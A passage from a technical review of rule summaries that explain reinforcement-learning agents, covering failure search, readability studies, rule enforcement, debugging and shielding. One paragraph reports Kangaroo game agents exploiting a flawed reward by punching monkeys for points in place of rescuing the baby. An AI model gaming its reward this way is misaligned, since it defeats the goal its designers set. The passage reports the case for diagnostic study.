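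Another way to find important states is to look for episodes that end badly. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a program that searches for such episodes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most promising candidates.

STARLA starts with ordinary episodes (1,500 for CartPole). It treats two states as the same kind if the agent's value estimates for every action fall into the same bands. It then trains a classifier to predict failure from the kinds of state in an episode. To create new candidate episodes, it either joins the start of one episode to the end of another where both contain the same kind of state, or changes one state slightly, such as by tilting the pole, and lets the agent continue. It keeps candidates that have a low reward or a high predicted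 chance of failure, or in which the agent nearly chose other actions. After up to ten generations, STARLA replays the candidates and discards any that the agent does not reproduce.

On CartPole, where a failure meant the cart ran off its track, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures with a budget of 5,441 episodes, while random testing found 1,789. On Mountain Car, with a smaller budget, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. When the starting episodes also counted towards the budget, STARLA's advantage shrank from 32% to 25% on CartPole and from 19% to 11% on Mountain Car. About a third of the random CartPole episodes failed, so failures were not rare in this test. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real agents, and note that random testing may do better where simulation takes little compute.

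They then fitted decision trees to a set of episodes, half of which were failures. The resulting rules predict whether an episode will fail, whereas the rules discussed so far predict an action. One CartPole rule predicts failure if an episode contains two kinds of state and lacks a third. In the first two, the cart is close to the right edge and the pole leans far to the right, so the agent can keep the pole from falling only by driving off the track. In the third, the cart is further from the edge and the pole is nearly upright, so the agent still has room to recover.

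The CartPole rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.9%. Precision depends on how common failures are, and half of these episodes were failures. At those medians, the rules wrongly flag about 1.25% of successful episodes. If one episode in 100 failed in use, only about 44% of the flagged episodes would be failures, and if one in 1,000 failed, only about 7% would be.

The accuracy may also be inflated. The failures came from the search and the successes from ordinary runs, so a tree could score well partly by separating search episodes from ordinary ones. Spliced episodes share long stretches with one another, so near-copies can end up in both the training and the test data.

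### Does DreamTest improve the search?

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of simulator runs needed to find failures. It uses the agent's training log to train a model that predicts each step of an episode, including the agent's actions, from a given starting set-up. It then scores thousands of set-ups with this model and runs only 50 in the real simulator.

The best version of DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in 50 runs on a parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best rival method. It found 12.2 on a self-driving task, compared with 6.8, and 21.5 on a walking humanoid, compared with 17.6, although the humanoid difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found fewer than one on the parking and driving tasks. DreamTest therefore improves the search, at least over the methods in the comparison, which did not include STARLA. Xu and colleagues did not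 fit rules to the failures, so their results don't show whether the extra failures would yield better rules.

When a genetic algorithm guided the search on the driving task, an average of 36.8 of the 50 runs failed, but 33 of these only repeated failures from the training log. Nearly all of the few new failures showed the same kind of crash, so rules fitted to all these failures would describe that crash in great detail.

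Rules fitted to the training record would partly describe mistakes that the agent no longer makes. On the parking task, Xu and colleagues reran roughly 118 set-ups that had ended in failure during training, and the finished agent succeeded in 71 of them.

### Which rules recur

Two logs of the same agent can produce different descriptions. Vadakattu and colleagues ran their whole procedure 50 times on a game where the player must find a key, unlock a door and deal with monsters on the way. The expected strategy, "collect key, unlock door", appeared in 34% of repetitions when each used 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful runs, and in 68% when each used 100 of both.

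Vadakattu and colleagues attribute the 34% to the program's time limit: it stopped pursuing an outcome if it could not collect enough successful runs in time. With the larger samples, a longer strategy that included the key, the door, a sword and a monster appeared every time. Small samples also produced misleading results. With ten runs of each kind, collecting the key scored an average of 0.75 as a step towards killing a monster, with single repetitions ranging from 0.1 to 1. With 50 runs or more, the average was about 0.2.

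Anyone publishing a rule summary can run a similar check. They would draw whole episodes at random from the log, with repeats allowed, until the new log has as many episodes as the original, then apply the same weights and fit the rules again. After repeating this 50 times, they would report how often each rule appears. This would show that the icy drop has weak support. If all 20 icy drops came from one of the log's 1,000 episodes, about 37% of the new logs would contain none of them, and the rule would be missing from those summaries even though it rests on 60% of the rows in the original weighted sample.

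A low count does not always mean that a rule is unreliable. If every drop has yellow tape in front of it, half of the summaries may test for the drop and half for the tape, while all 50 predict that the robot stops. The share of summaries that predict the same action in a given state is therefore worth reporting too. High agreement on actions but low agreement on rules suggests that readers cannot tell from the log which feature the agent responds to.

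### What readers need to know about the weights

A summary fitted to a weighted sample no longer describes typical behaviour. Stops make up 10% of decisions in the robot's log but 75% in the resampled version. A learner that uses the most common action as its default would therefore choose "stop" and list the conditions for driving, and a reader would reasonably think the robot mostly stands still. The weighted summary also omits the painted line, where the robot stopped 400 times.

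The published rules should therefore include the formula for the weights, the source of the value estimates, and the rules' fidelity on both the weighted sample and the original log. The counts beside each rule should come from the original log. The entry for the icy drop would show that the situation arose in 20 of 10,000 decisions, that the robot stopped every time, and that the rule learner counted each of those decisions about 300 times.

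## How many rules a person can use

Every rule, count and note in a published summary takes time to read. The number of rules a person can manage depends on the rules themselves, because two sets of the same length can take very different amounts of work to use.

### Length and effort

To predict a robot's next action from an unordered rule set, a reader looks for a rule whose conditions all hold. This takes longer when there are more rules or more conditions per rule. The default action applies only when no rule matches, so a reader has to rule out every rule to be sure of it. With 15 rules, that takes at least 15 checks, even if the default is the most common action.

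Overlapping rules add work when they name different actions, because the reader has to work out which one takes priority. Exceptions add little text but are easy to miss. Someone who finds the rule "stop at a closed door" may not read on to the case in which the robot keeps going.

Even a short rule can be useless if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to agents that play video games from the screen. The trees test 16 features that a neural network computes from the image, and these features have no clear meaning. On one path for a Ms. Pac-Man agent, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. A reader can follow these conditions without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the path into plain English,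 but the result only restated which features were above or below their thresholds.

Weighted sums require arithmetic. The same paper fits a linear formula to an agent for Road Runner, another video game. To predict the action in one example state, a reader has to do 13 multiplications and combine the results with a constant. The total is 8.52, which rounds to action 9. An arithmetic error that lowered the total by 0.03 would give action 8 instead.

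### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured some of these differences with invented rules about aliens. Participants read rules describing one alien's food preferences and decided whether a recommended meal agreed with them in a given setting, such as a snowy weekend. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not use their own knowledge of what they eat. A parallel set of experiments used symptoms and medicines in place of settings and meals.

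In each domain, one experiment varied the length of the rule set (2, 6 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in a recommendation (2 or 5). Another added one to five new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as the alien checking the news or coughing, and a later line might use "windy" as a condition. The third experiment varied how often the same conditions appeared in different lines.

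Almost every addition to the rules made people slower, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. Accuracy changed little. Participants seemed to prefer one long line to several short ones that each defined a concept for the next, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected that naming a concept once would save time over writing out its definition each time.

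Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added two more tasks. In the simulation task, participants used the rules to work out the answer themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether a change to the inputs would change the correctness of a suggested answer. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. Across tasks and domains, new concepts hurt performance most, followed by extra length and then repeated conditions.

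For a policy summary, this suggests repeating "wall ahead" in three rules rather than defining "blocked" as "wall ahead OR lava ahead" and making readers look up the definition. The advice probably doesn't extend to concepts readers already know. "Lava ahead" is itself shorthand for a pattern of pixels, but readers don't need to look it up. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. Rule learners such as the one in AIX360 penalise every condition equally, whether or not it is familiar.

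The effect on accuracy may not stay small outside the study, where participants had at most ten lines of rules in front of them and checked one case at a time. An operator watching a moving robot may have only a few seconds, in which case a slow reader will give a wrong answer or none. Longer explanations can also cause errors directly. In a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted the output of a house-price model less accurately when the explanation was longer.

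Shorter explanations are not always better. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied the completeness of explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for people to understand the system accurately. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, question the assumption that simpler rule models are more interpretable. They focus on plausibility, roughly how readily a reader accepts a rule as an explanation. Plausibility is risky to aim for, though, because the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study readily accepted plausible rules that hid the classifier's use of race.

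The best measure of simplicity may also depend on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) describes an algorithm that searches for accurate models and uses people's performance, instead of a fixed formula, to judge how interpretable the models are. The models it found tended to be simple in different ways on different datasets.

### Studies of people reading about agents

In the alien experiments, the rules were the whole system. With a trained agent, a reader can apply the rules perfectly and still predict the wrong action, because the rules themselves may be wrong. Suppose a reader applies the rules correctly in a share r of cases, and the rules match the agent in a share f. If the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out, then:

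```
share of the agent's actions predicted correctly  =  r × f
```

Simulatability, how well a person can predict the agent from the explanation, depends on how often the rules match the agent's actions and how often the reader applies the rules correctly. If both rates are 90%, the reader predicts only about 81% of the agent's actions.

The human study in *ReShap* measures only r. Fifty people saw a decision tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent and worked out which action it gave in four states. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, whether or not the tree matched the agent. Qian and colleagues also recorded response times, then asked people how much they trusted the tree on a five-point scale. The procedure follows a protocol from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler and colleagues, 2025), in which people use the readable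 policy to infer actions by hand.

The value of f for these readers is also unclear, because the paper's fidelity figures are for the full tree, while the published tree has only three levels to make it legible. Participants may also have worked with a different tree from the published one. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands, but the published tree begins by testing feature 13, and the feature values in the paper's worked examples are all below 20. Since everyone saw the same kind of summary, the study could not show whether a shorter tree or another format would have worked better.

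*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) compared two formats for summarizing the policies of robot teams that divide tasks among themselves. Its own summary combines a table showing which robots do which tasks with a list of rules about the order of tasks. The alternative gave each robot a separate flowchart. Twenty people used both formats, half starting with each, and answered six questions per format, such as whether a certain task must always come before another.

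| Measure | Table and ordering rules | Separate flowcharts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 6 | 4.25 | 3.1 |
| Response time | similar | similar |
| Rated completeness | slightly higher | slightly lower |
| Six other ratings, including understanding and trust | no significant difference | no significant difference |

People answered 71% of questions correctly with the rules and 52% with the flowcharts, yet they rated the two formats almost the same, even after being told their scores. The one difference in ratings could be chance, because seven independent ratings with no real differences would still produce at least one significant result at the 5% level about 30% of the time. A study that asked only which summary people liked would have missed most of the benefit.

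The flowcharts did not show how robots cooperate, so part of the benefit probably came from better information rather than a better layout. Participants also saw rules for only the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated episodes, not for the whole policy. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different plans. A three-plan summary would therefore cover only three episodes, and a reader could answer every question about them correctly while knowing little about the other 97.

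Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people with demonstrations instead of rules. Thirty-nine participants watched two simulated robots cross small grids, took practice tests, and then predicted the robots' routes on new grids. In the practice tests, some participants also had to explain their answers, and others had to correct a wrong route first. The type of practice test made no significant difference to the final predictions. The task mattered more, and people did better with a robot taxi than with a robot that could pick up a skateboard to save energy.

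Narayan scored each prediction by whether the route was optimal and by regret, the reward the predicted route would lose compared with the optimal one. Regret would also suit studies of rule summaries, because it separates harmless wrong predictions from dangerous ones.

Readers may also want to know about a robot's costs and rewards. Of the 25 participants who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about these, and they generally predicted the robots better than the others did. This is weak evidence, because the groups that reasoned in other ways had only one to four members each. Still, if many readers reason from what the robot gains or loses, a rule set that leaves out rewards gives them little of the information they rely on.

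### Parameter counts and language-model judges

Experiments with people take time and money, so many papers instead report the number of parameters, which is a poor measure of a reader's effort. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique tree for Lunar Lander has 31 parameters. So does an ordinary tree with ten tests and eleven outcomes, counting a feature and a threshold for each test and one parameter for each outcome. To predict one action, a reader of the oblique tree has to evaluate two tests with eight weights each, which takes 16 multiplications. A reader of the ordinary tree makes three or four simple comparisons if the tree is balanced.

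The way of counting matters too. *ORCAID* gives a decision tree a size equal to the number of input features times the number of leaves, plus the depth of every leaf. Take a tree with eight leaves, each three tests deep:

```
with  2 inputs:   2 × 8  +  3 × 8  =   40
with 17 inputs:  17 × 8  +  3 × 8  =  160
```

The second tree counts as four times as large, although a reader makes three comparisons in either case.

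*ORCAID* supplements its count with ratings from six language models. Each one rated a surrogate's explainability from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, then chose between two surrogates. Seven questions came from a published checklist for explaining reinforcement learning, and the experimenters added eight about rules and trees. They withheld the performance figures to keep them from influencing the ratings.

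| Task | Size, oblique rules / tree | Average rating, oblique rules / tree | Judges who chose the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 24 / 185 | 4.3 / 2.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Hopper | 720 / 4,238 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,215 / 6,032 | 2.6 / 3.0 | 3 of 6 |

The rules won unanimously on the other six tasks as well. On Hopper, however, the two substitutes for human readers give different results. The rules have about a sixth as many parameters as the tree, but the judges rated the tree slightly higher and split evenly when choosing between them. Few people would want to read either model in full, but only human readers could settle which measure is more accurate.

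The ratings also seem to depend on which model the rules are compared with. The oblique rules for Half Cheetah scored 2.6 beside a decision tree and 3.5 beside Cubist. If the judges saw the same rules both times, changing the competitor shifted the score by 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The ratings can therefore rank two models in the same comparison, but they don't give a fixed measure of how readable a model is.

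*ORCAID* justifies using the judges by arguing that human evaluation is expensive, specific to an audience and possibly biased. It leaves testing whether the judges agree with human readers to future work. Dependence on the audience is hard to avoid, because a control engineer may understand a weighted sum more easily than a warehouse manager. The judges also gave opinions instead of predicting actions, and Boggess and colleagues found that people's opinions of a summary can differ from how well they use it. A modest check would be to have a few dozen people predict actions from the same surrogates and compare their accuracy with the judges' ranking.

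### Two, five or fifteen rules

Suppose a warehouse robot's log has 10,000 decisions. In 7,000 of them, the robot takes the default action, which is to drive on. The other 3,000 fall into 15 kinds of situation, four of them critical, and each kind needs its own rule.

| Situation | Decisions | Conditions in its rule | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf ahead | 1,400 | 1 | no |
| Closed door | 800 | 1 | no |
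| Low battery | 300 | 1 | no |
| Person ahead, less than two metres away | 200 | 2 | yes |
| Parcel on board, at its delivery point | 150 | 2 | no |
| Ice and a drop | 20 | 2 | yes |
| At a junction, forklift close, forklift moving | 15 | 3 | yes |
| Lift doors open, no lift behind them | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Seven other situations | 15 each | 3 each | no |

If the rules never overlap and are always right, the results are:

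| Rule set | Fidelity | Critical situations covered | Conditions to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rules, the most common | 92% | 0 of 4 | 2 |
| 5 rules, the most common | 98.5% | 1 of 4 | 7 |
| 15 rules | 100% | 4 of 4 | 35 |
| 5 rules, the four critical ones and "shelf ahead" | 86.45% | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| 8 rules, the five most common and the other three critical ones | 98.95% | 4 of 4 | 14 |

Going from 5 rules to 15 raises fidelity by 1.5 percentage points and gives the reader five times as many conditions to read. Most of the extra conditions are for seven routine situations that together make up about 1% of the log. The set of eight rules leaves these situations out and still covers every critical one. Maximising fidelity alone would not produce this set, because a rule for a routine situation with 15 decisions corrects more errors than the rule for the open lift doors.

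The longest rule set can be the worst for prediction if people make more mistakes applying it. Suppose people apply 5 rules correctly 98% of the time and 15 rules correctly 90% of the time. The five most common rules give the robot's actual action 98.5% of the time, so people using them predict 0.98 × 98.5% = 96.5% of its actions. All 15 rules together are always right, but people using them predict only 90%. The 98% and 90% rates are guesses, and someone with plenty of time might do nearly as well with 15 rules as with 5. Choosing a length for a real summary would require measuring these rates on its intended readers.

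### Ordering, questions and coverage charts

Writing exceptions separately can shorten a summary a great deal. Suppose a robot turns at a wall unless two things are both true, such as "left side blocked" and "right side blocked". An unordered rule set needs two clauses for this, "wall ahead AND left side free" and "wall ahead AND right side free". If the rule has k unrelated exceptions with two conditions each, the unordered version needs a clause for every way of avoiding all of them:

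```
unordered clauses:           2ᵏ clauses with k + 1 conditions each
one rule with exceptions:    2k + 1 conditions

k = 1:     4 conditions against 3
k = 2:    12 conditions against 5
k = 3:    32 conditions against 7
```

Writing rules with exceptions may save more space than effort, because the reader still has to check each exception before trusting the main rule. Narayanan and colleagues report that, in a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately with unordered rules than with an ordered list. That experiment didn't involve agents or test the hierarchical layout that Coppens and colleagues suggest.

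Another option is to answer questions on request, as Hayes and Shah's program does. Boggess and colleagues tested such answers on 21 people, with questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. The answers separated conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the comparison answers listed only definite conditions. For example, two robots can complete task C only after task A, and task B may also have to come first. With the fuller answers, people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better for all three kinds of question and were no slower. They also rated the fuller answers higher on all seven scales.

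Participants read answers to questions the experimenters chose, so the study did not test whether people know what to ask. Answers on request can also be long. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, answers about when the robots do a task contained 153 conditions, all marked as uncertain. The comparison method produced 267 conditions.

A coverage chart may help readers decide which rules to read first. *AutoDOViz* lists first the rule that covers the most decisions, then the rule that covers the most of the remaining decisions, and so on. It charts each rule's coverage and shows each rule's weight in a tree map, a rectangle divided into tiles. None of the tasks in the tool's user study involved the rules, so the benefit of these charts to readers is still a guess.

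A rule's coverage is a poor guide to its importance. The rule for ice and a drop covers only 20 of 10,000 decisions, so in a tree map ten centimetres square its tile would be less than five millimetres wide. Colouring each tile by how much return a wrong action would lose could draw attention to it.

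## Using the rules to test, correct and constrain an agent

People also use rules to look for faults in an agent, repair it and restrict what it may do. These uses test the rules as well as the agent, because an error in the rules that a reader might never notice can change what the agent does.

### Enforcing rules to find weaknesses

LEGIBLE, a method Tappler and colleagues published in 2025, looks for decisions an agent has learned in one situation but not in similar ones. It uses RIPPER to mine 600 recorded episodes for rules about which actions the agent takes and avoids. An action counts as avoided in states where the agent's network gives it the lowest value, so the method needs those values as well as a log of actions. LIME scores steer RIPPER towards features that seem to influence the agent's choices. LEGIBLE then discards rules that are right less than 90% of the time or apply in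 less than 1% of states.

The next step extends the rules by symmetry. If a Pac-Man agent avoids going north into a wall, it should presumably avoid going east into one. Someone who knows the game has to specify this symmetry as a metamorphic relation, the software-testing term for a known link between changes in a program's input and changes in its output. For example, testers who cannot define a cat still know that rotating a picture should not change whether a program recognises a cat in it. In Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn, so each mined rule becomes four. In the driving tasks, the relations swap left and right and apply a rule about one nearby car to the others.

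Finally, the program enforces each extended set while the agent plays. If the matching rules prescribe exactly one action, the program takes it. Otherwise, it blocks the actions to avoid and takes the remaining action that the agent values most. Tappler and colleagues count a set as revealing a weakness when it raises the average return significantly (p < 0.05) over 250 episodes of Pac-Man or 100 of driving.

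They compared the extended rules with two kinds of random interference. One forced or blocked random actions in 3% of states. The other used random rules with the same lengths and feature values as the mined ones. The table shows how often each kind revealed a weakness, averaged over five agents per task.

| Task | Random actions | Random rules | Extended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 0% | 1% | 13% |
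| Pac-Man, small, no capsules | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Pac-Man, medium, no capsules | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Pac-Man, original | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Pac-Man, original, no capsules | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Highway | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Highway, fast version | 7% | 20% | 12% |
| Merging | 9% | 24% | 16% |
| Intersection | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Roundabout | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The extended rules revealed weaknesses in 5% to 16% of tests. The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 24%, but in its table the 24% is for random rules on the merging task. Random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended rules on both highway tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not suit these tasks, or that the agents generalise well there but have other faults.

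Some of the apparent weaknesses may be due to chance. If the significance test was one-sided, about 5% of rule sets with no effect would pass it, which could account for the entire pass rate on the highway task. All the tests of one agent also use the same unguided average, so if that average was poor by chance, many rule sets would look helpful at once.

### Rewards before and after

To improve an agent, the program goes through the sets that revealed a weakness and keeps each one that raises the return further. The final combinations contained two to five sets on average. For comparison, Tappler and colleagues also trained agents for twice as long without rules.

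| Task | Agent alone | With rules | Gain | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 24% | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, small, no capsules | 450.6 | 635.7 | 41% | 447.9 |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 20% | 1,371.4 |
| Pac-Man, medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | 25% | 789.4 |
| Pac-Man, original | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 27% | 1,552.4 |
| Pac-Man, original, no capsules | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 52% | 796.4 |
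| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 165% | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 303% | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 21% | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 10% | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 115% | 499.0 |

The gains in the table come from dividing the mean returns. For the fast highway, the paper reports a gain of 274% in one place and 273% in another, but dividing the means gives 303%. Averaging the five agents' separate percentages could explain the difference, but the paper does not describe its calculation. The gain at the intersection could be due to chance, since the two means have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.5.

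On the other ten tasks, the rules clearly helped more than extra training did. Extra training had almost no effect in Pac-Man. Tappler and colleagues call its effect on driving slight, although it raised the return by 65% on the highway and 54% on the fast version. Those agents had evidently not finished learning, which may partly explain why even random rules often improved them.

### What an improvement proves

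Suppose a Pac-Man agent meets 100 walls in each direction and walks into 2 to the north, 2 to the south, 2 to the west and 20 to the east. The mined rule "avoid going north if there is a wall to the north" is right 98% of the time. When the rule is extended to all four directions, it is right in 374 of 400 cases, or 93.5%. Enforcing the extended rules prevents 26 wasted steps, 20 of them at the eastern walls, where the rules describe the agent least accurately.

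Enforcing a rule changes the agent's action only where the two disagree. If enforcing the extended rules improves the return, the agent must therefore break them somewhere and do worse as a result. Tappler and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise, in which the agent has learned a good decision in one situation but not in similar ones. Evidence that the original rule describes the agent has to come from that rule's accuracy on recorded decisions.

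The failure to generalise is the most likely explanation in Pac-Man, but the experiment does not isolate it. Each extended set includes the original rule, which can be wrong in up to 10% of the states where it applies. Part of any gain may therefore come from correcting the agent in the situation where the rule was mined. Enforcing the original rule alone would measure that part.

On two Pac-Man levels, the return rose when the program enforced four versions of the rule "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and the nearest food is not that way". On one of these levels, the rules mined from the agents for south and west had four to six conditions, so they applied in far fewer situations than the simple version.

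### Debugging an agent with rules

Rules can also help explain a known fault. In Pac-Man, eating a capsule makes the ghosts harmless for a while. Tappler and colleagues saw that agents trained with PPO, a different learning algorithm, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into ones that were still dangerous. On the small level, the rules mined from PPO agents mentioned ghosts about as often as those from the standard agents (78% against 82%), but mentioned whether a ghost was harmless much less often (21% against 60%).

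This is consistent with the agents' recklessness, and the difference goes the same way on all three levels tested. But the percentage cannot identify a reckless agent by itself, because the standard agents' figure on the original level is only 13%, lower than the reckless agents' figure on the small level. A more direct test would be to change only whether a ghost is harmless and check whether the agent still chases it.

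Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) ran a test of that kind in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they built agents that first turn the screen into named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action from those quantities alone. They trained a small network to choose the action and distilled it into a decision tree with VIPER.

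In the published Pong example, the tree chose the action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by copying the opponent's position. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle more reliable to track.

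Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Their agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary deep networks trained on the screen image. Maps of which parts of the image mattered to the deep networks had looked sensible, highlighting both paddles and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues repaired their own agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining them. The retrained agents could play with the opponent's paddle visible or hidden.

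The tree suggested that the agent relied on the paddle's position, and hiding the paddle confirmed it. But as in the example of the yellow tape in front of every drop, a tree that tested the ball's position instead could have matched the agent almost as well. Nobody would then have had a reason to hide the paddle.

LEGIBLE's test would miss a fault that appeared in Kangaroo, another game in the study. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to stay there and punch. A rule describing this behavior would be accurate, and blocking the punches would lower the return. The fault was in the reward, and Delfosse and colleagues fixed it by adding a reward for getting closer to the baby.

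Bad distillation can also create faults that the agent doesn't have. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) distilled similar agents into if-then rules that vote on the action. The table gives their Pong scores with exact object positions, averaged over five episodes. The maximum is 21, and random play scores −20.7.

| Network and inputs | Network's score | Rules' score |
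|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, selected inputs | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| Two hidden layers, all inputs | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| One hidden layer, selected inputs | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| One hidden layer, all inputs | 17.0 | −15.8 |

The last agent wins most points, but a player following its rules loses nearly all of them, so someone who debugged the agent by reading its rules would be studying a much weaker player. Removing irrelevant inputs before training made the rules much better in Pong, but not in Boxing, where the best rules used all the inputs and scored 91.2, compared with 93.0 for the network. Grandien and colleagues concede that even their successful rule sets are hard to interpret, because they contain many long rules and several with conflicting actions can apply at once. Anyone who finds a fault in the rules should reproduce it in the agent before trying to fix it.

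### Rules as guardrails

McCarthy and colleagues proposed feeding rules back to the agent as constraints, but a rule mined from behaviour can preserve the agent's mistakes or add new ones. In Pong, a rule to follow the opponent's paddle would accurately describe the agent's behaviour, but enforcing it would make the agent's dependence on the paddle permanent.

Enforcing a simplified rule can make a safe agent dangerous. The warehouse robot's log of 10,000 decisions included 1,000 states with ice alone, where it drove on, and 20 with both ice and a drop. The rule "if there is ice, drive on" matches the robot's action in 1,000 of these 1,020 states, or 98%, and applies to 10.2% of the log, so it passes both of LEGIBLE's thresholds. Enforcing it would send the robot over the edge in the other 20 states.

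LEGIBLE would reject this rule if the fall showed up in its tests. But if icy drops occur in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 250 episodes has a 78% chance of containing none. The rule would then look harmless, or perhaps even helpful if it made the robot hesitate less on ordinary ice.

Someone therefore has to judge a rule before enforcing it by checking the cases where the agent broke it, since those are the only logged decisions that enforcement would change. In the lava grid, the agents broke the rule "turn if lava is ahead" 1% of the time and stepped into lava each time, so the rule would make a good guardrail. For the rule about ice, however, every exception was a correct stop, which enforcement would have prevented. Situations missing from the log need separate thought. So does the form of the rule, because forcing an action overrides everything else the agent has learned, while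 blocking one lets the agent choose among the rest.

The alternative is to write the constraint from knowledge of the task. In shielding, a monitor checks each action the agent proposes against a requirement that people specified in advance, and replaces any action that would break it. The requirement isn't derived from the agent's behaviour, so it can't reproduce the agent's mistakes, but people can still specify it incorrectly.

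Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, combined a written requirement with a surrogate, a decision tree distilled from the agent. The agent drives a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid with three passengers, each of whom reappears at a random place after being collected. The requirement was to visit a petrol station at least every 30 steps, which the agent had never learned to do. A program constructed a new controller that always meets the requirement and follows the tree as often as it can.

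Over 1,000 steps, the new controller collected 122 passengers on average. The tree alone collected 147 and the original network 159, but neither had to visit the station. The guarantee depends on the model of the grid being correct, but not on how well the tree imitates the network, because the tree only suggests actions. A poor tree would reduce the number of passengers collected but would not cause a missed visit.

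The same paper describes a weakness of shielding. When the experimenters added a wall that was absent in training, the shielded taxi got stuck. The network kept selecting moves through the wall, and the shield could only replace them with arbitrary moves. The constructed controller steered towards areas where the surrogate's output was more certain and got past the wall. This was a single demonstration, so it does not establish how often shields fail this way.

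### Proofs about the rules and proofs about the agent

The lava grid also shows why a proof about the rules does not apply to the agent. The rules predict a turn whenever lava is directly ahead, so one can prove from the text alone that an agent following them never steps into lava. The actual agents sometimes did, because their policies differed from the rules.

A proof about the rules covers more of the agent's behavior when fidelity is high, but still not all of it. If the rules match the agent in 99.9% of states and the mismatches are spread evenly, then in about 10% of 100-step episodes the agent takes at least one action the proof does not cover.

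People still check surrogates because checking the network can be too slow. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used a solver to search for taxi runs with a chosen property, such as the taxi collecting a passenger who was not the closest. With a surrogate made of five small trees, the solver found runs of six to nine steps in less than half a second on average, but with the network, it had not finished searching for a two-step run after 20 minutes.

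A run found this way can be replayed with the network in control. The network reproduced between 77% and 90% of the runs, depending on their length and the passenger. The method also found cases where the taxi hit a wall or circled without collecting anyone, which had not appeared in any of the many ordinary simulations. Surrogates are therefore useful for finding faults, since replaying a run shows whether it is a false alarm.

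An empty search result cannot be checked this way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues state that if the surrogate has no violation of a given length, the network may still have one. The false alarms show that the two policies differ, but the search cannot find errors that the network makes and the surrogate does not.

They suggest a weaker kind of surrogate that would make a proof carry over. Instead of one action, it would give a set of actions M(s) for each state:

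```
if    π(s) is in M(s)                  for every state s
and   every action in M(s) is safe     for every state s
then  π(s) is safe                     for every state s
```

For the lava grid, the set might be "left or right" whenever lava is ahead. The first line is the hard part to establish, because it must hold in every state and a log covers only some of them. It would also be false for the lava agents, which sometimes go forward. The paper left building such surrogates to future work. The rules of Coppens and colleagues also accept several actions, but come with no guarantee for unrecorded states.

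Another way to avoid the problem is to run the surrogate in place of the agent, as Bastani and colleagues intended for VIPER's trees. The proof then applies to the policy in control. With the single tree in control, the taxi would have collected about 8% fewer passengers.

### Which agents researchers have studied

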